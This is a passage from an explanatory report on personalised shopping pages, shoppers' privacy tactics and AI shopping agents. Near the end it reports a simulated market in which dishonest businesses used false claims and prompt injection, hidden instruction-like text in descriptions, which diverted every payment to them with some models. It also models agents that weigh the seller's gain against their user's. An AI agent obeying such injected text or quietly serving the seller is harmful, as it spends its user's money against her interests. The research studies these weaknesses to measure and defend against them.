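An audit can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that repeating earlier audits took about nine person-months, and that the situation had changed significantly after three years. It recommends automating audits and running them continuously.

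Auditors can sometimes detect a change in a ranking rule without knowing the rule. Waldfogel (2024) measured how Amazon's own brands ranked against other products with similar characteristics. In October 2023, they fell about 10 places relative to those products, a month after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a large platform with special legal duties, and shortly after the FTC sued the company. Other common brands showed no such change, which suggests that Amazon changed how it ranked its own products.

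The change is stronger evidence than the ranking gap at any one time, because Amazon's brands may have merits that outsiders can't measure. Schleef describes simulations by Reimers and Waldfogel in which this kind of comparison could not reliably show whether a platform was biased. The Amazon study also covers general rankings, not personalised ones.

### Does it help to tell people how a page works?

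Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, ran an experiment for the UK government with 8,009 people. Participants stated their preferences for headphones and how much they would pay, then chose from a simulated shop with 432 models. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four rankings, in some cases with extra features such as labels. In the table, overspending means paying more than the price of the model that best matched a person's stated preferences.

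| Ranking based on | Chose best match | Average overspending | Found the site trustworthy | Called the ranking fair once they knew how it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and value for money | 19% | £3.41 | 73% | 73% |
| Preferences and the shop's revenue | 6.6% | £7.96 | 73% | 62% |
| Household income | 1.5% | £17.17 | 73% | 57% |
| Chance | 2.6% | −£15.60 | 73% | 61% |

The ranking in the first row has an advantage because the researchers used its own scores to define the best match. People trusted all four versions of the site equally, and 76–78% in every group called it transparent. They did notice when the products were a poor fit: about 70% of those shown the income-based ranking said the products reflected their preferences, compared with 80% of those shown the preference-based one. The figure was 77% for the ranking that also served the shop's revenue, so most people who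 saw it noticed little wrong. Older people, infrequent online shoppers and people with little confidence in their digital skills tended to overspend most.

A message explaining the ranking made almost no difference. With it, 20% of people chose their best match, compared with 19% without it. But the message appeared only with the ranking designed to serve consumers, where people had little to guard against, so the experiment doesn't show what such a message would do on a page that favours the shop.

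Adding "sponsored" labels to the revenue-based ranking reduced the share of people who chose a product in the labelled positions from 38% to 30%, but people ended up no closer to their best match. In the e-book experiment described earlier, labels had no significant effect.

People responded more when the researchers showed them the best match they had missed. Among those who had not chosen it, 66% of people who had seen the random ranking said they would switch to it, compared with 48% of those who had seen the preference-based ranking. These choices were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay for the headphones, but they suggest that many people can recognise a better product when they see it.

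In Schleef's experiment, 284 participants chose between lotteries with real-money prizes of $0, $5 or $10, and each person tried two rankings. One ranking put the lotteries that best suited the person's attitude to risk first. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide. Participants knew they were using two algorithms, labelled 1 and 2, but not how the algorithms worked.

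Participants adapted to some extent. They picked the top lottery 45% of the time with the better ranking and 21% of the time with the biased one, and went about two places further down the biased list. Even so, the lotteries they chose with the biased ranking were worth about $0.57 less to them per round, allowing for their attitude to risk. They took about 18 seconds per choice with either ranking, so they could not have recognised the better one from the time it saved.

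After ten rounds with each ranking, people could pay for a higher chance of using one of them in the last ten rounds. The price was high enough that the extra winnings alone could not justify paying. On average, people paid $0.14 for the better ranking. The main problem in the July 2026 version of the paper is that their payments were largely unrelated to how much they had gained from the better ranking. Differences in gains and time saved, together with the order in which people saw the rankings, explained about 3% of the variation in payments.

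These people had seen both lists, and the items differed only in the chances of winning each prize. An online shopper normally sees only one list, and its products differ in many ways. She may still learn something from experience. Schleef cites a 2024 experiment by Fong, Natan and Pantle in which people learned about a ranking algorithm after it changed, although nobody had told them it had.

### Menus that reorder themselves

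Software designers studied a related problem when programs began to rearrange their own menus. In 2004, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere published a laboratory experiment in which 27 people used three kinds of menu, each with four items set apart at the top. In one, these items never changed. In another, the user chose them, and in the third, the software chose them from the user's recent or frequent commands.

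People were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the one that rearranged itself. The menu they arranged themselves was not significantly slower than the fixed one under some conditions, and most people liked it best. One likely reason the self-rearranging menu was slower is that someone who has used a menu many times can go straight to "Print" from memory, without reading the list, but only if it stays in the same place.

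In a later experiment (2008), Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues varied an adaptive interface's predictability and its accuracy, meaning how often it offered the right command. Users were more satisfied when either improved, but accuracy did more than predictability to help them work faster. People may therefore be happy with an interface they can't predict if it is usually right, so a shopper's satisfaction with her page is weak evidence that she understands it.

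In 2010, Findlater and McGrenere reported that a personalised menu can help with the current task but make users less aware of the program's other features. A shopper could likewise find her usual coffee quickly and never learn that the shop sells a better one.

These findings apply most directly to repeat purchases. Someone who buys the same milk every week will notice if the app moves it, and she can tell whether finding it takes longer. She has no such memory when she buys her first coffee machine. Shoppers often can't judge a page as quickly as people can judge a software menu, because menu users usually know which command they want and find out within seconds whether the menu has helped. Unlike a seller, the maker of a word processor has little to gain from steering users to "Print" instead of "Save".

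## What can shoppers do on their own?

A shopper who can't judge the page she is shown can still change what the shop knows about her, or improve her alternatives to buying there. Most of the familiar tricks change what the shop knows. They also remove any benefit she got from personalisation, because the software uses the same records to find a chair she will like and to estimate what she would pay for it.

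### Logging out, clearing history and blocking trackers

Logging out removes the simplest way for a shop to connect a shopper to her record. But the shop may still recognise her browser by a cookie, a small file it stored there on an earlier visit. Among people looking for dining chairs at Wayfair, Korganbekova and Zuber found that 38% had logged in at least once, and the site recognised another 38% by cookies alone. It never recognised the remaining 24%. In Wayfair's app, 84% had logged in and under 8% went unrecognised, so it is harder to avoid recognition there. A shopper who logs out can also lose a discount, like the one Cheaptickets gave logged-in users on some hotels.

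A shopper who logs out and clears her history, which deletes the cookies, looks like a new visitor when she returns. Apple's Safari browser automatically deletes many cookies if she doesn't visit the site for seven days. A tracker blocker stops third-party cookies, which let a shop advertise to her on other websites and recognise her if she clicks on the ad. Safari and Firefox already block them, and Chrome had planned to do so in 2024.

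Korganbekova and Zuber estimated how much shoppers lose from such restrictions. They split up Wayfair's browsing records, retrained its ranking software on the fragments, and simulated how people would search for and buy chairs on the resulting pages. They measured a shopper's gain from a purchase, minus the effort of scrolling and clicking. Their two-year experiment had switched personalisation off entirely, whereas these restrictions leave it running on poorer data.

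| What the shop can use | Average gain per purchase, compared with a bestseller list | Loss from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | $25.30 | none |
| Only the last seven days | about $20.50 | $4.78 (19%) |
| No third-party cookies | about $18.30 | $6.98 (28%) |

One passage in the December 2024 version of the paper gives $18 for the seven-day limit, but its detailed results give about $20, as does the June 2024 version by Korganbekova and Zuber.

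When the software had only seven days of history, the share of clicked products that it would have recommended fell by nearly half. This was partly because the median gap between visits was eight days, so many shoppers came back just after their record had gone. Software with 60 days of records did about as well as software with 180, provided it could recommend enough products. Clearing the history every two months therefore probably won't make recommendations much worse, but it also won't hide much from the seller.

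The losses fall mainly on people who find searching a burden. Under the seven-day limit, shoppers with above-median search costs lose $8.51 and the others lose $1.06. Without third-party cookies, the losses are $12.05 and $1.92. In the second simulation, the worst-off shoppers are those who dislike searching and are also sensitive to price. The software no longer has the data to identify them as wanting cheap chairs, so it shows them more expensive ones, and they leave or settle for something they like less.

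These figures come from a favourable case for personalisation. Zuber worked at Wayfair, which profits from recognising its customers. The ranking gave no weight to margin and the simulation held prices fixed, so a shopper who hides her history from a shop that uses it to steer her towards high-margin products or set her prices may lose less, or even gain. The simulation also leaves out shoppers who would log in if they saw a poor page. It models a restriction that affects many people at once, so the software learns from short histories. If only one shopper clears her cookies, the software can still learn from everyone else's full records, and her loss could be different.

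### Recognising a shopper who hides

Korganbekova and Zuber also tested a way to recognise shoppers without knowing exactly who they are. The software compares activity on an unknown device, such as clicks and purchases, with the records of known customers. It also uses the IP address, which often identifies a household's internet connection. It then calculates how likely the device is to belong to each customer and builds the page for the most likely one. To test the method, the researchers took people whom Wayfair had already linked to several devices, hid those links from the software and had it predict them.

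With this method, shoppers lose $3.06 per purchase compared with full recognition. The researchers say it recovers up to 56% of the loss, which is correct relative to the $6.98 lost when browsers block third-party cookies. But they simulated the method with the estimates for cookie-recognised shoppers, which they also used for the seven-day limit. The method recovers about 36% of the $4.78 lost under that limit.

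A shopper who clears her cookies to avoid being recognised can still be identified by software that looks at her internet connection, her device and what she clicks on. She could switch to another connection and device, but she can't easily disguise her clicks while shopping for the chair she wants. The same software restores personalisation for shoppers who never meant to hide and whose browsers deleted their cookies by default. When it misidentifies a shopper, she gets a page built for someone else.

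### Comparing shops, abandoning baskets and refusing loyalty cards

Comparing shops works differently, because it doesn't depend on what the seller knows. Even a seller that knows exactly how much she values the plain coffee machine can't charge her 100 if she has found it elsewhere for 74. The cost is her time. Suppose other shops' prices are spread evenly between 70 and 90, and checking one more shop takes effort she values at 2. If the best price she has found so far is p, one more check saves her on average

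(p − 70)² / 40

At a price of 80 this is 2.5, so she should keep looking. Once she finds a price below about 79, she should stop. The method works best for identical products with a model number. For a dress, she has to judge the fit as well as the price, though a second shop may show a dress at the top of its list that the first shop placed far down.

Shoppers can leave goods in the basket to look hesitant, hoping the shop will send a discount code. Suppose 100 people abandon the plain machine, which costs the shop 60 and sells for 80. Forty would come back and pay 80 anyway, and sixty would buy only at 72. The shop earns 1,200 if it sends everyone a code for 8 off and 800 if it sends none, so it sends the code and the forty save 8 each. Now suppose another 100 people who would have paid 80 also abandon their baskets to get the code. The shop would earn 2,400 with the code and 2,800 without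 it, so it stops sending the code, and the sixty who were truly hesitating go without a machine.

The trick therefore works only while few people use it. A shop that keeps records can also stop sending codes to customers who always wait for them. It usually needs an email address to send a code, so the shopper usually can't use this trick and stay anonymous. While she waits, the machine may sell out or go up in price.

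The cost of refusing a loyalty scheme is easier to calculate. A household that spends $400 a month at a shop with a 2% reward gives up $96 a year. The benefit is less certain. The shop loses one way to link in-store and online purchases, but the FTC staff found that an email address given at checkout can link them too. Membership can also mark a shopper as a regular who needs no discount, as in the staff's pharmacy example.

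### When does it pay to say less?

Shoppers can lower the price they pay by hiding information about their tastes, if the seller adjusts its price to account for what it doesn't know. Ichihashi (2020), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, models a seller with several products that learns something about a shopper's tastes, recommends one product and sets its price. With more information, the seller makes a better recommendation, but it also infers that the shopper probably likes the product a lot, so it charges more.

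Suppose a shopper is considering two products that cost nothing to supply, each equally likely to be worth 100 or 60 to her. She decides in advance how much to reveal about which one she prefers.

| How often the seller picks her favourite | Chance the product is worth 100 to her | Price | Her average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (she reveals nothing) | 50% | 60 | 20 | 60 |
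| 70% | 60% | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| 100% (she reveals everything) | 75% | 100 | 0 | 75 |

The shopper in the example does best by revealing something but not everything. At 70%, the seller would earn 60 at either price, and the example assumes that the seller chooses the lower one. If she reveals slightly less, the seller earns more at the lower price.

Now suppose the seller promises to set its prices in advance and use the shopper's data only for recommendations. Her own disclosure no longer affects the price, so she has no reason to withhold anything. The seller expects this and charges 100 from the start. Ichihashi proves that, in this kind of model, the promise benefits the seller and harms the shopper.

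An earlier version, Ichihashi (2019), compares the result to a tragedy of the commons. When many shoppers face the same price, each gets a better recommendation by revealing more, and no single shopper's choice changes the price, but their combined choices raise it. This fits the most common kind of personalised page, where the ranking varies between shoppers but the price does not. A shopper who withholds information from such a page gets a worse match at the same price. If all shoppers withheld a little, prices might fall, much as the hotels in Kaye's simulation charged less when the ranking was less accurate.

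The model assumes that all products cost the same to supply, so the seller has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Ichihashi notes that different costs would probably change what shoppers want to reveal. Our shopper's three coffee machines have different costs and margins, so she also has to consider what the shop would do with more information about her.

### Proving something without revealing everything

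Shoppers sometimes gain by revealing more. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) study shoppers who know what a product is worth to them and can prove it. The seller draws conclusions from both what these shoppers reveal and what they withhold.

Suppose a single seller has no supply costs, and shoppers value its product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. If shoppers disclose nothing, the seller charges 50 and the average shopper gains 12.5. If they can only reveal their exact value or stay silent, none of them can do better than they would with no disclosure. The seller charges anyone who reveals her value that full amount. In the worst case, the seller assumes that a silent shopper values the product at 100, so everybody reveals and nobody gains anything.

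The outcome improves if shoppers can prove that their value lies in a range. A shopper who shows that hers is between 25 and 50 pays 25, one between 12.5 and 25 pays 12.5, and so on. Those above 50 can't prove that they belong in a lower range, so they pay 50 as before. Shoppers' average gain rises to about 16.7 and the seller's profit rises from 25 to about 33.3, with no shopper worse off. Ordinary tracking settings don't offer this choice because a shopper can only turn them on or off.

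When sellers compete, a simple choice between sharing information and withholding it can be enough to help a shopper, if she can choose separately for each seller. In the earlier example of a street with a shop at each end, both shops charge 1 if neither knows where shoppers stand. When both know, a shopper at distance 0.1 from the nearer shop pays 0.8. If she instead reveals her position only to the far shop, that shop cuts its price to zero to win her. The near shop can infer from her silence that she is among the quarter of shoppers closest to it, but it doesn't know her exact position. Its best price for that group is 0.5. Shoppers in the middle reveal themselves to both shops and pay less than 0.5. Everyone pays less than the original price of 1, and the average price falls to 0.375, compared with 0.5 when both shops know everything.

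Even in this favourable case, the near shop learned something from her silence. In less favourable cases, shoppers who stay silent can end up paying more or not buying. In the earlier example of the plain coffee machine, 400 keen shoppers would pay 100 and 600 others would pay 80, and the shop charged everyone 80. Suppose 300 of the others now prove that they would pay no more than 80. The shop still charges them 80, but 400 of the 700 shoppers who said nothing are keen. It therefore raises the price for the silent group to 100, which brings a profit of 16,000 instead of 14,000. The keen shoppers each pay 20 more. The other 300 silent shoppers, who may simply value their privacy, no longer buy because the price is more than they would pay.

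How much a seller can infer when a shopper shares no data depends on why people withhold it. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* points out that the saying "if you've got nothing to hide, you've got nothing to fear" holds only if people value privacy purely as a means to an end. If many people value privacy for its own sake, a shopper who shares nothing looks less suspicious. Sellers can also infer less from missing data when a browser blocks trackers by default.

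A shopper's data can reveal information about people like her, even if it doesn't name them. In the earlier A/B test, data from visitors who searched for beans let the shop predict how the next bean searcher would behave. Ali and colleagues cite several models in which people share too much because they ignore the effect on others. Suppose a shopper accepts a voucher worth 2 for data that will cost her 1 in higher prices later. She gains 1, but if the data also helps the shop charge ten similar people 0.50 more each, they lose 5 in total. They can't stop her from sharing, and hiding their own data protects them less once she has.

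Consumers' control over their data may also weaken over time. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2023) models a platform that gradually lowers its privacy protection. In the long run, consumers in the model lose their privacy and get little from the platform, but keep using it heavily.

Platforms whose interests conflict with shoppers' may also control the tools for selective disclosure. Gambato and Peitz (2025), in *Platform-enabled information disclosure*, model a platform that earns money from sellers and decides what shoppers can reveal. If shoppers would come anyway, the platform does best by letting them reveal nothing, since disclosure lowers prices. It offers better tools only if these attract enough extra shoppers. A shopper can improvise by deleting some cookies and keeping others, but she has to guess which ones make her look keen to buy. In the paper's example, someone deletes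 the cookies of certain airlines before buying a ticket, so as not to look keen to fly.

### Sending false signals

Instead of hiding, a shopper can behave in a way that she hopes will change her page. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference between a naive and a strategic user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic user chooses her behaviour to maximise

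E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

where Z is what the algorithm shows her at each step, B is how she responds, U is what she gets out of it and E means the average. Her response today affects what she sees tomorrow, so she may skip a cat video she would enjoy in order to avoid a month of cats.

To test whether people do this, the researchers built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The player chose every song at random, whatever the listeners did. Before the second five-minute session, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped more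 songs within the first five seconds.

Listeners over 35 adapted too, though younger ones relied more on skipping. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers, and its counts varied considerably between runs. Some people browsed privately or kept separate accounts for different moods. One disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoided clicking on ads for fear of seeing them everywhere.

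The experiment shows that people try to train algorithms, but it did not test whether this improves their recommendations. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes that software may misread such behaviour and become less accurate. In Hannak and colleagues' tests, choosing cheap hotels changed the order of results on Priceline, but did not clearly move cheap hotels up. If a shopper clicks only on cheap coffee machines, the software may classify her as short of money, or as someone who likes small machines. A purchase is the strongest signal, but buying a product she doesn't want just to send that signal means paying for it or going to the trouble of returning it.

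False signals can also keep affecting recommendations after a shopper stops sending them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Users changed what they engaged with during the campaign, the recommendation software learned from these changes, and their feeds stayed different afterwards. The platform also became more engaging, which was unintended. Similarly, a shopper who spends a week pretending to want budget furniture may see it for longer than she intended.

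### Acting as a group

One person's clicks barely affect software trained on millions of people, but a small group that coordinates can have a large effect. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who want a music service to recommend a little-known artist to other listeners. They insert one of the artist's songs at carefully chosen points in their own playlists, which the service uses to train its software. The study measures their influence by

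amplification = share of recommendations the song gains / share of playlists the fans changed

An amplification of 1 means the fans have influence in proportion to their numbers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the study's summary, reports that groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could win a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

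The researchers tested this on a model that a major streaming company had released publicly, so a live service with defences against manipulation might respond less. Shoppers would also find the tactic harder to use, because fans can edit a playlist for free, whereas a shop's software learns much from purchases, which cost money. A group that wanted the unfamiliar coffee machine to appear higher could add it to baskets and wish lists, but its manufacturer could organise the same campaign and would have more to gain.

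Some users act for others' benefit. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models people who jointly promote content they think a recommendation system neglects, and takes examples from grassroots campaigns and a small survey of 100 Americans. The clearest success in shopping came from volunteers who took screenshots of Instacart rather than trying to influence its algorithm. The company later ended its item price tests.

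## Can an AI shopping agent even the balance?

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares or buys on a shopper's behalf. Its most obvious benefit is that it makes searching easier. In the previous section's example, the shopper valued the effort of checking one more shop at 2 and stopped at the first price below about 79. The price of the coffee machine plus the value of her search effort averaged about 79. If an agent cuts the effort to 0.1 per shop, she can keep searching until she finds a price below 72, and the average total falls to about 72.

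Sellers also find it harder to steer shoppers when searching takes less effort. An agent that reads the whole page would have found the basic product, which shopper A preferred but didn't look for because searching took too much effort.

Millions of people can already use such agents. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web without being asked, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. Meta offers a rival called Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

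### Turning down good deals

Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, show that if sellers know an agent's buying rule and set their prices accordingly, another rule is better for shoppers than the obvious one of buying whenever a product is worth more to the shopper than its price. In their model, only the seller knows what its product costs to supply. The algorithm bases its recommendation on the product's value to the shopper and its price, and the shopper hears about the product only if it is recommended.

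Suppose the product's value to shoppers is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and so are sellers' costs. The best rule for shoppers is to buy at a price p only if the product is worth at least 4p − 100 to them. The table shows how this rule affects a seller with a cost of 20 and 100 shoppers.

| Price | Sales, obvious rule | Profit, obvious rule | Sales, best rule | Profit, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
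| 30 | 70 | 700 | 80 | 800 |
| 35 | 65 | 975 | 60 | 900 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 40 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |

The seller charges 60 under the obvious rule and 35 under the best one. Shoppers' total gain rises from 800 to 2,100, while the seller's profit falls from 1,600 to 900.

The price falls because the agent refuses some purchases that would benefit the shopper. At a price of 40, it won't buy for anyone who values the product at less than 60, so the seller loses a third of its sales by charging 40 instead of 35. At prices below about 33, the agent buys even for some shoppers who value the product at slightly less than they pay, which rewards the seller for keeping the price low.

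The rule also prevents some worthwhile purchases. A seller with a cost above 50 sells nothing, even to a shopper who would pay 100. Averaged over all sellers, shoppers still gain twice as much as under the obvious rule (8.3 each instead of 4.2), and sellers earn half as much. Their combined gain is the same under both rules in this example.

Sellers can't undo this by learning more about shoppers. Suppose the seller learns exactly what the product is worth to each shopper. Under the obvious rule, it would charge each shopper that amount and leave her no gain. The best rule adapts by accepting only prices up to half that amount. A shopper who values the product at 80 then pays 40, and one who values it at 60 pays 30. The average price is still 35, and total gains and profits don't change. Ichihashi and Smolin prove that this holds generally in their model, provided the algorithm accounts for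 what the seller knows.

In practice, the agent would have to keep to its rule even when an exception would benefit a particular shopper. The rule may also work less well if she already knows about the product and can buy it without a recommendation. A shop that charges everyone the same price won't lower it for one customer's agent. A company whose agent has millions of users might be able to lower prices this way, but a shopper who programmed her own agent could not.

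### Withholding the best match

An algorithm can also keep prices down through its choice of seller. *Buyer-Optimal Platform Design* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2023) studies a platform that matches each buyer with one seller, who then names a price. The platform knows how much each buyer would pay for quality. Sellers don't, but they know how the platform matches people, so they can work out what kind of buyer to expect.

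Suppose a booking site has 60 guests, 30 of them keen on quality, and 60 hotels with one room each. Half the rooms are good and half are basic. A good room is worth 150 to a keen guest and 100 to any other guest. A basic room is worth 75 to a keen guest and 50 to any other guest. Providing a room costs nothing.

| Who gets the good rooms | Price of a good room | Price of a basic room | Guests' total gain | Hotels' revenue |
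|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 keen guests | 150 | 50 | 0 | 6,000 |
| A random 30 (15 keen, 15 others) | 100 | 50 | 1,125 | 4,500 |
| 20 keen guests and 10 others | 100 | 50 | 1,250 | 4,500 |

The first arrangement puts the guests who care most about quality, the keen guests, in the best rooms, but the hotels know this and charge them everything the room is worth to them. In the third arrangement, a good hotel has a one in three chance of getting a guest who would refuse to pay 150, which is just enough to keep its price at 100. For this to work, ten keen guests have to stay in basic rooms. Everybody gets a room, but the mismatch reduces the combined gain of guests and hotels by 250.

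If keen guests are common enough, the arrangement that is best for guests can reverse the usual order, so that the worst hotels receive only keen guests and the best hotels receive a mixture of keen and other guests.

The mismatch is useful only because hotels set prices after they are matched with guests. Condorelli and Szentes find that if hotels post prices first, the platform sends keen guests to the best hotels, whether it is designed to help guests or hotels. Guests can end up better or worse off than when prices are set after matching. In an example where quality is spread evenly and keen guests are fairly rare, guests are better off with posted prices if keen guests value quality more than twice as much as others.

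Condorelli and Szentes conclude that distorting matches is an inefficient way to help buyers. They suggest giving buyers more power after the match instead, for example by letting them make offers, as Priceline and eBay do. Few people would want to haggle over every purchase, but an agent could do it for them.

### What agents pick from a page

These theories assume the agent knows what a product is worth to the shopper and follows its rule without error. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how real models choose. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked each model to pick one that would suit a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomly changing the positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts.

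The table shows the results for three models. The first two rows and the price row are calculated from the study's published estimates. If position made no difference, a model would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of identical products: best place | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
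| Choice of identical products: worst place | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| A product usually chosen 10% of the time, if labelled "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same product, if labelled "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The same product, if rated 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The same product, if priced 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each favoured a different position within it. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could, without losing sales, roughly double its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and raise it by about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

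The models were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored. Advertising could still pay, because it usually buys a better position as well as a label. The "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect, although the researchers assigned it at random. In a real shop, the platform decides which products get such a label, so it could use labels to steer agents.

A shopper can't easily correct these biases by instructing her agent. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but position still mattered. When the researchers gave the models a plain list of product data, with no page layout or pictures, the models still favoured products in particular positions.

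The models sometimes chose the wrong product even when one was plainly the best. When the products differed only in price and one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. When one had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer mistakes, and newer models generally did better than older ones. The latest models in the study almost always followed simple instructions, such as staying within a budget or buying a certain colour.

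Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI agents. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced large gains, including one of 24 points for a phone cover.

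The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether agents are easier to sway than people. The models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to earlier estimates for human shoppers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, by Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), also found agents to be "strongly biased choosers", even though they lack the limits on attention and memory that explain many human biases. In later work, Cherep and colleagues report that the same small edits to product pictures shifted the choices of both AI models and people.

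AI companies have since released much more capable models, which probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes. It is less clear how the models' preferences for particular positions have changed. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. An update to an agent can therefore change which products sell, even if the shop and its customers stay the same.

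### When the seller has an agent too

An agent could also ask sellers questions and compare their offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes or building services, along with extras such as parking or outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, ask about prices and extras, and pay for one of the offers it received. The researchers scored each purchase as

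customer's gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that books a restaurant without the required parking therefore spends the customer's money for nothing.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Results were worse when agents had to search for themselves, but the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who bought from the cheapest business with the right dishes without knowing about its extras.

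Seeing more businesses made the agents' choices worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The argument that agents help because they can look at everything therefore holds only if they do look at everything and can use what they find well.

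The agents' largest bias was towards the first offer they received, which they chose between 60% and 100% of the time. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price, which removes much of the benefit of easier searching.

The order of the search results, however, hardly affected the better models. This seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues, who found strong position effects in two of the same models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the tasks were different. In the mock shop, an agent chose a product directly from the page. In the simulated market, the list showed only names and descriptions, and the agent then had to contact businesses and wait for offers. The order in which those offers arrived may have influenced the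 agent's choice as page position did in the mock shop.

Several businesses in the simulation tried to mislead the agents by claiming false awards, inventing happy customers or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, where a description contains hidden text that looks like an instruction to the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

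### Do weaker agents get worse deals?

Differences between agents could create a new gap between buyers. Those with cheap agents would pay restaurants that lied to the agent, while those with good agents would get accurate comparisons. One open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

More expensive or famous models were not always better, though. GPT-OSS-20b, a free model small enough to run on a good home computer, did better for its restaurant customers than GPT-4o. The small models did well when the search results were good but fell behind when they had to sort through poor ones. A well-designed market can therefore narrow the gap. The simulation compared the models' results but did not measure how much one customer loses when another in the same market has a better agent.

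Whether shoppers without agents lose out also depends on whether shops can tell who is using one. Suppose our shop sells the plain coffee machine, which costs it 60, to 100 people. Those with agents will pay no more than 74, because they know about the other shop, while the rest will pay 80. With 40 agent users, the shop earns 1,200 if it charges everyone 80 and sells only to the other 60 people. It earns 1,400 if it charges everyone 74, so people without agents also get the lower price. But if the shop can recognise agents and offer only them a discount, it earns 1,760, and people without agents pay 80 again.

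With 20 agent users, a shop that had to set a single price would charge everyone 80, because it would earn 1,600 instead of 1,400. Other shoppers therefore benefit only if more than 30% of customers use agents and the shop can't treat the two groups differently.

A shop that recognises a particular model can also arrange the page for it. On the estimates above, GPT-4.1 would choose the product in the top left corner 37% of the time when all the products are identical, but Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only 11% of the time. A shop that wanted to sell the fancy coffee machine could put it first for GPT-4.1 and second for Claude Sonnet 4. The shop would then be arranging the page for the shopper's agent instead of for the shopper, who might never see it.

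### Whose agent is it?

So far, the agent has worked only for the shopper. Ichihashi and Smolin's model also covers an agent that gives some weight to the seller's gain. The table uses the same seller as before, with a cost of 20 and 100 shoppers. In each row, the agent uses the best rule for the weights it is given.

| Weight on the seller's gain, compared with the shopper's | Price | Sales | Shoppers' total gain | Seller's profit |
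|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 60 | 2,100 | 900 |
| Half as much | 43 | 70 | 1,517 | 1,633 |
| More than the shopper's | 60 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

In the last row, the agent recommends the product to everyone who values it at more than the seller's cost of 20. They value it at 60 on average, which is also the price, so as a group they gain nothing. The combined gain is larger than in the other rows, but the seller gets all of it. An agent that knows shoppers' tastes well can therefore leave them better off than searching alone, or much worse off, depending on what its owner has told it to maximise.

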